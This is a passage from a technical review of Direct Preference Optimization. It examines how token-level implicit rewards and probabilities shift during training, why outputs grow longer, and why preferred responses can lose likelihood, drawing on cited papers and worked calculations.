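Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) give a less favourable example in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*. Their prompt asked the model to sort five numbers in descending order and give the first. The DPO model gave low rewards to some wrong tokens, such as "13", but its rewards were otherwise nearly uniform, and it missed subtler differences between the responses. This too is a single pair, and the researchers chose it to show the advantage of their own method.

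Search provides more indirect evidence. If a model is optimal, the log-probability of a partial response already reflects the value of the remaining text, so searching for probable text is the same as searching for high reward, after allowing for the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with the preferred summaries for 256 held-out posts. Five beams raised win rates by 10 to 15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

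The researchers interpret the later decline as over-optimisation of an imperfect learned reward. The initial gain is consistent with DPO having learned to assign useful credit to individual tokens, but beam search finds more probable text with any language model. Running the same search on the SFT model would help separate DPO's contribution from that of the search.

### How varied pairs narrow the choice

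Training on many pairs can separate tokens that a single pair can't. Suppose one pair prefers "Canberra, certainly" to "Sydney, perhaps", and training brings its margin to 2. Let $c$ be the implicit reward of "Canberra" minus that of "Sydney", and $k$ the implicit reward of "certainly" minus that of "perhaps". The pair requires only that

$$c + k = 2$$

The city could account for the whole margin ($c = 2$, $k = 0$), or the adverb could ($c = 0$, $k = 2$). The model could even favour the wrong city ($c = -1$, $k = 3$). If each training step changes the two differences equally, both end at 1.

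Now add a pair that prefers "Canberra, perhaps" to "Sydney, certainly", with the same margin:

$$c - k = 2$$

The only solution to both equations is $c = 2$ and $k = 0$. No label marked the city as the important part, but "Canberra" recurs in the preferred responses, so the updates in its favour add up, while the updates to the adverbs cancel.

The example depends on the network treating the adverbs alike after either city. If it could adjust each context separately, it could fit both pairs without changing the cities' probabilities, by making both adverbs more probable after "Canberra" and less probable after "Sydney". The example also depends on the data containing the second pair. In the Olmo 3 data, the larger model wrote the preferred responses, and its favourite phrases may predict the label as well as its better answers do. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't separate the phrases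 from the better answers.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) makes a general argument of this kind. It shows that rewards for individual steps, learned only from whole-sequence results, can be good enough to find a near-optimal model. The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with sequence length if the data covers the steps that the new model will take. Overrating one step can offset underrating another in a sequence's total, but the errors can't offset each other in every combination when many sequences reach and leave the same state by different routes.

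Jia and colleagues recognise that this reasoning helps little with language models. Each context contains all the text before it, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Covering individual steps therefore means covering whole responses, which is much harder. For example, if a new model makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more probable, the whole response becomes about 13,800 times more probable. Their step-level bounds are more useful in settings such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

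Neural networks process similar contexts in similar ways, though, which may provide some of the sharing that the formal model lacks. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) offers encouraging evidence from mathematics. Its models use the same log-ratio reward as DPO and were trained only on labels for whole solutions. Their rewards for individual steps outperformed baseline methods on the MATH benchmark, and further training on step labels brought no improvement. A step usually contains many tokens, so this doesn't show that the models credit the right tokens within each step.

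### Credit tied to particular words

The network may also share the wrong things. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model of the kind used in RLHF. They trained both from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same form of loss. The explicit model computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the response's tokens.

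To see what each learns from a pair, they derived how one training step changes the reward of a different response, assuming for simplicity that the internal representations stay fixed. The explicit reward rises if the new response's representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. The change in the implicit reward also depends on whether the tokens match. For two positions, with token $u$ in the new response and $v$ in the preferred one, the step contributes an amount proportional to the similarity of their contexts times

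$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[u = v] - p_v(u) - p_u(v) + \sum_w p_u(w)\,p_v(w)$$

where $p_u$ and $p_v$ are the model's next-token probabilities in the two contexts, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

Suppose "glad" and "happy" each have a probability of 0.4 in the same context, and many other words share the remaining 0.2. If the preferred response contains "glad", $\rho$ is about 0.52 for "glad" and −0.48 for "happy". The step therefore makes "glad" more probable and "happy" less so, although they mean nearly the same thing. This happens because both words are candidates for the same position, and the effect is strongest when both fit the context well.

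Razin and colleagues also prove that, for single-token responses and fixed representations, the implicit reward never learns to distinguish between two tokens that are absent from the training pairs. Its accuracy on them stays at 50%. The softmax terms of the preferred and rejected responses cancel, so training changes only the logits of tokens in the training pairs, and any change in the implicit reward is the same for all other tokens. An explicit reward model can rank the unseen tokens correctly if its representations capture the relevant difference.

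In a small experiment, the researchers trained every parameter of four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses were four handwritten ones that agreed, and the rejected responses were four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the ranking of the paraphrases. Such a narrow dataset gives the network little chance to separate meaning from wording, and ordinary preference data is more varied.

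They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger datasets, UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for mathematics. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
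| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results fit the theory well. Both rewards were nearly perfect on held-out problems from the same dataset, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell almost to chance on another mathematics dataset. The chat results are more mixed. The implicit reward started out less accurate on chat, but rewording lowered its accuracy by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit reward. Razin and colleagues attribute the lower initial accuracy to held-out responses already using different words from the training responses. The implicit reward also did better than the explicit one when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code, which they leave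 for future work to explain.

A highly accurate implicit reward doesn't necessarily make the model write better responses. In another experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-1B to judge routes through a network of points, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, but the model didn't generate a single correct route. The implicit reward can favor a correct route by a wide margin even when the model is unlikely to generate that route.

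### Token credit that moves during training

If token credit does become more accurate with training, its early values should predict its final ones poorly. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ordinary DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and measured tokens' implicit rewards on 200 samples at 15 points during the run. The tokens with the largest implicit rewards, positive or negative, overlapped by only 56% between early and late training. The ranking of tokens gradually came to resemble the final one.

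Earlier work had found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues argue that these reflect an early stage of training rather than a permanent flaw. They compared token rankings during training with the final ranking and found that the ranking changes and then settles. They didn't compare the final ranking with human judgments of which tokens mattered, so their results don't show that it is correct.

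Their method, Se-DPO, uses this changing signal to weight tokens during training. It multiplies each token's implicit reward by a credit $c_t$ before adding the terms of the margin:

$$m = \sum_t c_t^{w}\, \hat r_t^{\,w} - \sum_t c_t^{l}\, \hat r_t^{\,l}$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is β times the token log-ratio, and $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected responses. Setting every credit to 1 gives ordinary DPO. Suppose each token's implicit reward is a true signal plus independent noise. For a given total signal, the noise in the margin is smallest when each token's credit is proportional to the size of its signal divided by the variance of its noise.

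Neither the signal nor the noise can be observed directly, so Se-DPO uses the size of the current implicit reward in place of the signal and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token as a guide to the noise. A very small neural network turns these two numbers into a credit, and Se-DPO scales the credits in each response to average 1. Training uses ordinary DPO for about the first 4% of steps, then recomputes the credits at every step. In a timing test on a 3-billion-parameter model, this added about 7% to training time.

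With preference labels from one automatic labeller, Se-DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate compared with DPO, from 40.8% to 50.6% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.2% to 43.3% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. Responses on AlpacaEval 2 grew about 21% longer, but the length-corrected win rate still rose from 38.2% to 47.4%. On MT-Bench, which rates answers out of 10, the score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. With a second labeller it fell from 8.0 to 7.4, and the weakest categories were reasoning, coding and mathematics, where one wrong token can spoil an answer.

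Zhao and colleagues also tested a version that computed the credits once, at the end of the initial DPO phase, and then froze them. On the same 8-billion-parameter model with the first labeller, it scored only 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 38.3% on Arena-Hard. They conclude that credits need to change with the model. But they computed the frozen credits when training had barely begun and the implicit rewards were still small and noisy. Testing frozen credits from a completed DPO run would show whether credits need continual updating or whether these were computed too early.

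Se-DPO also relies on DPO itself to identify which tokens matter. It gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities have already changed a lot, so if ordinary DPO has changed the probabilities of a stock phrase more than those of a correct fact, the new weights can reinforce the mistake.

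## How far do individual token probabilities move in practice?

DPO changes most token probabilities modestly and a few by factors of thousands. The clearest measurements come from Liu and colleagues, who trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, with five values of β between 0.1 and 0.005. They used about 64,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a random choice from the other three became the rejected one.

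### A small set of extreme tokens

For Mistral-7B, they took each token $v$ in the vocabulary and averaged its log-ratio over the $N_v$ places where it appears in the validation data:

$$\bar d(v) = \frac{1}{N_v} \sum_{\text{appearances of } v} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid \text{context})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid \text{context})}$$

DPO generally lowered token probabilities, but very unevenly. A small share of tokens had averages far from the rest, and this share grew as β shrank.

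An average log-ratio of −10 means the token became less probable by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A token with a probability of 0.5 would fall to about 0.00002. The average can also hide larger changes. A token that keeps its old probability in half of its contexts and has a log-ratio of −20 in the other half still has an average of −10.

The table shows the models' gains and losses as β fell. The scores are length-corrected win rates, in percent, against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

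| β | Mistral-7B score | Tulu-2-7B score | Mistral-7B ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 70.4% | 68.0% |

At β = 0.1, both models still gave the rejected response the higher probability in more than half of the pairs. Reversing the order takes large changes in probability, which a small β allows. But the Tulu model that ranked responses best could no longer write usable ones. A smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, showed a similar pattern. Its score rose from 4.82 to a high of 5.89 at β = 0.02, but its output degenerated at β = 0.001.

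Liu and colleagues suggest that the extreme tokens partly explain this sensitivity to β, because they can destabilise the model. They also conclude that a KL constraint on whole responses doesn't effectively prevent extreme changes to single tokens. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a token has probability $p$ at some position under the reference model, and training removes it entirely, sharing its probability among the other tokens in proportion. The KL divergence at that position is then

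$$-\log(1-p)$$

Lowering the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 adds at most about 0.01 to the KL penalty, whether the token becomes 22,000 times less probable or 22 billion times. The penalty stays small because it measures how much probability moves, and an unlikely token has little to move. β cannot target the extreme tokens either, since it multiplies every token's log-ratio by the same number. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this the isotropic scaling assumption.

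### The end-of-sequence token and longer answers

Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its response, had the largest fall in probability. In models trained with a smaller β, its probability fell further and answers were generally longer. At β = 0.01, Mistral-7B's average output was 75% longer than before DPO.

Lowering the end token's probability could make outputs longer. If a model has a 20% chance of stopping after each sentence, it writes five sentences on average, and if the chance falls to 10%, it writes ten. But the evidence is a correlation across training runs, and β also changes the probabilities of all other tokens. The end token's probability was also measured where responses in the dataset end, while output length depends on the chance of stopping in the model's own text. A model that has learned to write longer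 lists would also give the end token a low probability until the list was complete.

The same researchers tried a version of the loss that has no reference model and uses β times the log-probability of the response as its reward. It gave the end token more extreme probabilities and produced outputs about twice as long as DPO's. It also distinguished less between the ends of preferred and rejected responses. This fits the idea that a lower end-token probability lengthens answers, though here too the whole training objective changed.

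Other explanations of the longer answers involve the lengths of the training responses. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, attribute them to datasets in which most preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes them to the DPO loss, which sums log-ratios over tokens. A longer response adds more log-ratios to the margin, so length itself can bias the reward. The paper proposes SamPO, which computes the margin from equal numbers of tokens in the two responses.

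*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses like those in the training data, but that length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward on responses unlike them. A model can therefore look unbiased on held-out pairs and still favour length when it generates text. None of these accounts rules out a role for the end token, since a learned preference for length must partly take the form of a lower probability for that token.

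### Formatting tokens in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta changed how DPO treats special formatting tokens. These include headers, which mark the source and destination of each message, and termination tokens, which mark where a turn ends. Meta used six rounds of SFT and DPO, mainly for the 405-billion-parameter model, with β set to 0.1. When the formatting tokens contributed to the loss, the developers saw some models repeat themselves at the end of a response and others stop abruptly.

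The developers hypothesize that these tokens appear in both responses, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. This fits termination tokens better than opening headers, whose gradient terms cancel like those of any shared opening. A termination token follows different text in each response, so the two pushes may only partly offset each other, and the net push can be up or down. That could explain why the symptoms included both stopping too late and stopping too early.

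The first fix masked the formatting tokens, which removed their log-ratios from the sums for both responses. The DPO loss then doesn't act on these tokens directly, although training on other tokens can still shift their probabilities. The second fix added the SFT loss on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve formatting and stop the preferred response from losing probability.

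The report doesn't compare results with and without either fix, so it's impossible to tell how much each one helped. It is still useful evidence about scale, because Liu and colleagues measured token changes only in a 7-billion-parameter model and say that larger models need separate study. The Llama 3 developers report trouble with termination tokens when training a model more than 50 times as large, but they don't measure how far the probabilities moved.

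### How much of the fall comes from outliers?

An average for each vocabulary token doesn't show how much a few positions with large drops contribute to the change in a whole response. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and looked at individual positions. After DPO, most token log-ratios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in each response was most often around −10. A typical response therefore contained at least one token that had become thousands of times less probable.

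For the other two models, they counted outliers, defined for DPO as tokens with a log-ratio below −2.

| After DPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens measured | 58,655 | 55,261 |
| Mean log-ratio, all tokens | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Share of tokens that are outliers | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Mean log-ratio of outliers | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Lowest log-ratio | −22.6 | −57.4 |

These figures imply that outliers account for about 68% of the net fall in log-probability in both models. The remaining tokens became only about 10% less probable on average in Mistral and 5% in OLMo. Im and colleagues argue that this is why DPO can improve a model's writing while lowering the probability of its training responses, since the model still behaves roughly as it did before at most positions.

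The 68% is partly a result of selecting the tokens with the lowest log-ratios, which will always account for a large part of any fall. If the log-ratios followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread, the same share of tokens would account for about 41% of the fall. The actual fall is more concentrated in these tokens, and a bell curve would almost never produce a value of −57.

Part of the reason is that a token's log-ratio can fall without limit but can rise only until the token's probability reaches 1. If a token starts at a probability of 0.9, its log-ratio can rise to at most 0.105. The softmax effect described earlier adds to the imbalance by weakening the push on likely preferred tokens and strengthening the push on unlikely rejected ones.

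Many of the outliers are ordinary tokens. In Mistral, the most common were full stops, line breaks, "the" and commas. In OLMo, line breaks were the most common, with 197 of 1,016 outliers, followed by the end token, with 37. These counts partly reflect how common line breaks and commas are in any text. They are compatible with Liu and colleagues' result for the end token, because a token that appears once per response can have the largest average fall and still make up a small part of the total.

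### A penalty on the pair's total probability

Im and colleagues attribute these falls to the fact that the DPO loss omits the normalising constant $Z(x)$, so nothing in the loss prevents the pair's total probability from falling.

Their remedy adds a penalty for changing that total:

$$R = \lambda \left( \log \frac{P_\theta}{P_{\text{ref}}} \right)^2, \qquad P = \bar\pi(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi(y_l \mid x), \qquad \bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

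Here $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses this mean because whole-response probabilities are so small and so sensitive to length that their raw sum would be unstable. If the two means start at 0.5 each and end at 0.55 and 0.45, the penalty is zero. If they end at 0.45 and 0.35, their total has fallen by a fifth and the penalty is positive. The resulting method, N-DPO, also divides each implicit reward by the response's length.

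To see which tokens the penalty affects, they derived its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{2\lambda}{P_\theta} \log \frac{P_\theta}{P_{\text{ref}}} \sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|} \sum_t \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The logarithm is negative when the total has fallen, and a training step on the penalty then raises the probability of every token in both responses, including the rejected one. When the total has risen, the step lowers them all. The researchers conclude from the token probability in the last denominator that the least likely tokens dominate the correction.

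That conclusion is right about the direction, but the formula overstates the size of the effect. The ratio would be in the millions only if the numerators were similar, but the numerator also shrinks when a token is unlikely, and the push on a token's own logit is again proportional to $1-p$. A token with a probability of one in ten million therefore gets only about twice the push of a token at 0.5, and a hundred times that of one at 0.99.

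The penalty also acts on the total, so it doesn't prevent outliers. In a response of 200 tokens, a single log-ratio of −10 leaves $\bar\pi$ unchanged if the other 199 tokens each gain about 0.05. N-DPO's effect on outliers varies by model. In Llama, the lowest log-ratios moved closer to zero. In OLMo, the most extreme log-ratio went from −57.4 to −27.9, but the share of outliers rose from 1.8% to 5.0%, even with a stricter cut-off of −2.44. In Mistral, the outliers became more extreme, with their mean going from −4.1 to −6.0 and their minimum from −22.6 to −40.3.

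The mean log-ratio over all tokens also fell further with N-DPO than with DPO in both Mistral and OLMo. The penalty may not have caused this, because the researchers tuned each method separately for its score on an earlier version of AlpacaEval, and N-DPO ended up with about three times DPO's learning rate. Isolating the penalty's effect on outliers would require a run with N-DPO's settings but no penalty.

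N-DPO improved the models' performance. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks compared with the model before preference training.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, N-DPO | Benchmark change, DPO | Benchmark change, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.66% | 25.48% | −2.80 | −0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.72% | 24.97% | −3.25 | +3.04 |
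| OLMo-7B-SFT | 8.96% | 9.88% | −1.58 | +0.72 |

Llama's win rate rose by a relative 15%, although the paper's abstract reports a gain of more than 20%. The researchers also added the penalty to SimPO, a related method that uses length-normalised log-probabilities and no reference model. OLMo's win rate rose from 5.15% to 8.70%, while the other two models' win rates fell slightly.

Length normalisation may account for part of N-DPO's gain. In a separate comparison, removing the penalty (λ = 0) but keeping the normalisation lowered the win rate by 1.9 points for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for OLMo. These differences are smaller than the gaps between the paper's two sets of N-DPO scores. Llama, for example, scores 24.97% in the main results and 29.41% in this comparison. The evidence that the penalty itself helps is therefore weaker than the evidence for N-DPO as a whole.

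### Early and late positions

DPO's effect also depends on position in the response. Shao and colleagues measured the KL divergence at each token position between instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo families and their DPO-trained versions. In all three families, the divergence was largest early in the response and then declined. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on 1,000 instructions in a model based on Llama-3-8B after several rounds of DPO.

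Much of this decline would happen even if DPO treated all positions alike. Early in a response, many continuations are plausible, so probabilities have plenty of room to change. Later tokens are easier to predict from the preceding text, and Shao and colleagues found that the probabilities of these tokens reached about 0.9. Even if a DPO-trained model begins a response differently from the reference model, the reference model may continue in much the same way when given that opening.

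Token probabilities can also change extremely at late positions even when the divergence there is low. As calculated above, an unlikely token can lose nearly all of its probability while adding almost nothing to the KL divergence. The end token can matter a great deal at a few positions but barely affect a curve averaged over many responses.

Qi and colleagues tested how much the early changes matter by generating only the first tokens of a response with the DPO model and the rest with the reference model. For a given total divergence from the reference model, this gave a higher reward than blending the two models at every position. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on shortened responses. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was about the same with the first half of each response (25.19%) or the first 40% (24.85%) as with full responses (24.90%). It fell to 21.13%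 with the first quarter, slightly below the 21.45% of the model before DPO. They warn that such training may improve benchmark results without bringing the full response closer to what people want.

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had a language model complete the fragments and scored the results with a reward model. Even with short fragments, completions of the preferred response scored higher than completions of the rejected one. The gap grew with longer fragments, but by less and less. The experiment measures the quality of openings and does not directly show how DPO changes token probabilities.

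POET cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, then applies ordinary DPO. The length-corrected win rate rose from 12.9% to 24.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 16.9% to 28.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both starting from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For two models with more extensive prior instruction training, the length-corrected rate rose by only 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points, and the uncorrected win rates fell.

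Comparisons by Xiao and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes more from equal length than from greater emphasis on early tokens, which is the explanation they give. When they kept only the first quarter, half or three quarters of each Mistral response, the lengths still differed and the win rate was only 14.1 to 17.2%. SamPO, which equalises the number of tokens without favouring early ones, reached 22.4%. The method of Shao and colleagues, which gives early tokens more weight, reached 15.1%.

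POET also made the DPO models' answers 11 to 19% shorter. Cutting the longer response removes its end token but keeps the shorter one's. When the preferred response is the longer one, training on the pair therefore only lowers the end token's probability. If preferred responses are longer in most pairs, this should lengthen answers, not shorten them. In that case, unequal response lengths must affect output length in some way other than through direct training of the end token.

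Early tokens matter most when the opening decides the quality of the answer. For example, a refusal usually differs from a compliant answer in its first few words. On a safety test with harmful requests, POET raised the share of safe responses from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama 3. In mathematics, the decisive token may be the last one, and Xiao and colleagues note that truncation may then remove the difference that made one response better.

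Reinforcement learning can also concentrate changes at a small share of token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, the next-token distribution barely changed at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe and more than 98% with another. That training scored the model's own responses, while DPO usually learns from a fixed set of response pairs, so the contrast between two given responses can't be the only cause of sparse token changes.

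## Why does the probability of the preferred response fall?

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement by comparing a model before and after preference training. Displacement has occurred if the preference loss went down and the preferred responses still lost log-probability on average:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in D} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in D} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_w \mid x)$$

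Here $D$ is the set of training pairs. Displacement for a single pair is defined by the same comparison on that pair alone. Displacement doesn't require the preferred response to become less probable than the rejected one, and in their experiments the preferred response usually remained more probable. The average can also fall when most preferred responses become more probable. If nine preferred responses each gain 1 in log-probability and the tenth loses 20, the average falls by 1.1.

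The DPO loss allows the preferred response's probability to fall, as the four models with the same loss showed, but something else has to cause the fall. Researchers have blamed near-identical responses, earlier fine-tuning, networks with too little capacity, and interference between the gradients of the two responses.

### Near-identical responses

*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) reports that preferred responses lost probability when the two responses in a pair differed by only a few edits. It proposes a variant, DPO-Positive, that penalises such falls. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) starts from the same assumptions and works out what one training step does at each position when the responses differ in a single token.

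If the preferred response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment", the probability of "Positive" rises. Any shared words before it would cancel out. The fall in probability occurs at the next word, "sentiment", which appears in both responses. Yuan and colleagues assume that the model predicts "sentiment" better in the preferred response, and their calculation in effect treats the two contexts as sharing logits.

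Say "sentiment" has probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative". The preferred response pushes its logit up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The net push is downward, so the word becomes less probable in both responses. If only one other token competes with it, its log-probability in the preferred response changes by

$$-2(1-p_w)(p_w-p_l) = -2 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = -0.06$$

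times the step size, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are its probabilities in the preferred and rejected responses. On the same scale, the differing token gains 1 if "Positive" and "Negative" both start at 0.5. Seventeen later words like "sentiment" are therefore enough to outweigh the gain.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early, very small language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred response gave the right label and the rejected response gave the wrong one. The log-probability of the preferred response rose when the responses were just "Positive" or "Negative". It fell when both responses continued with "sentiment", and fell more when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

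This is good evidence that shared words after a difference can cause displacement. But few pairs in ordinary preference data look like this, and edit distance says little about displacement in that data. Razin and colleagues grouped UltraFeedback pairs by length-adjusted edit distance and trained on each group separately. The log-probability of the preferred responses rose in almost every group, and the few decreases were small.

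### Earlier fine-tuning on the preferred responses

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that the fall is what one should expect if SFT came first. Their argument rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The left side is the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference model. It is zero when training starts and negative as soon as the trained model differs at all, because a KL divergence between different distributions is always positive. (The two models appear here in the opposite order from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective.)

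The identity alone doesn't imply that the probability of the preferred response falls. Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible responses a probability of 0.5, and training moves the preferred one to 0.8 and the other to 0.2. Their log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92. The average is −0.22, as the identity requires, even though the preferred response has become more likely.

Developers often run SFT on the preferred responses before DPO. If SFT made the reference model's distribution match that of the preferred responses exactly, the average in the identity would be an average over preferred responses, and it would have to fall. SFT would already have raised the average log-probability of these responses as high as it can go, so any further change would lower it.

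Real SFT usually stops well short of that point, so the probability of preferred responses can still rise. The identity also holds for any training that starts from the reference model, so it can't explain what DPO in particular does or predict how large the fall will be.

Rafailov and colleagues have evidence that SFT makes a difference. When their Pythia summarisation model was trained with SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward of preferred responses stayed above zero. This evidence comes from one model on one dataset, and the results of Razin and colleagues below show that a preferred response can lose probability without any SFT.

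### When one step lowers the preferred response

A more general account starts from the gradients themselves. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. Each is a list with one number per parameter and gives the direction that raises that log-probability fastest. A DPO step on one pair changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

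where η is the learning rate. A small change in the parameters alters a log-probability by approximately the inner product of its gradient with that change. (To compute an inner product, multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results.) This gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

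The squared norm $\|g_w\|^2$ is the inner product of $g_w$ with itself. In a small step, the preferred response therefore rises only if

$$g_w \cdot g_l < \|g_w\|^2$$

Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". It allows three outcomes:

| Inner product of the gradients | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
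| Above $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Above $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

The preferred response can't fall while the rejected one rises, because the gap between them changes by $C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative.

Dividing the condition by the lengths of both gradients shows that the probability of the preferred response falls when $\cos\phi > \|g_w\| / \|g_l\|$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. A cosine is never more than 1, so this can happen only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. If that gradient is three times as long, the probability falls whenever the cosine is above one third.

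Yuan and colleagues report that the gradient for the rejected response is often larger than the one for the preferred response. One reason is that, under the softmax, unlikely tokens have larger gradients than likely ones. Earlier SFT on the preferred responses may also contribute, because it makes their tokens more probable and so shrinks their gradients, which average zero at the exact SFT optimum. If so, SFT contributes to displacement by making the condition harder to meet. This would fit the Pythia results, and displacement could still occur without SFT.

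Yuan and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected Reddit summaries rose and fell together from step to step. Both ended higher than they started in one run and lower in another. Ordinary DPO lowered both with Mistral 7B.

The condition follows from calculus and holds for any network when training takes a small enough step on one pair, but training on real data can depart from it. In the GPT-2 runs with extra words, the measured gradients met the condition, so the probability of the preferred response should have risen, yet it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too rough. The other tweets in each training step may also have contributed, since the preferred response for some of them was the opposite label.

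*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same kind of condition for the rejected response, but in terms of probabilities instead of log-probabilities. It shows that when the rejected response loses probability, the share that goes to the preferred response depends on how probable the preferred response already is and on how similar the two responses' gradients are. Current probability matters because a small change in a response's probability equals its current probability times the change in its log-probability. A preferred response that starts out extremely unlikely can therefore gain very little of the probability the rejected one loses, even if its log-probability rises.

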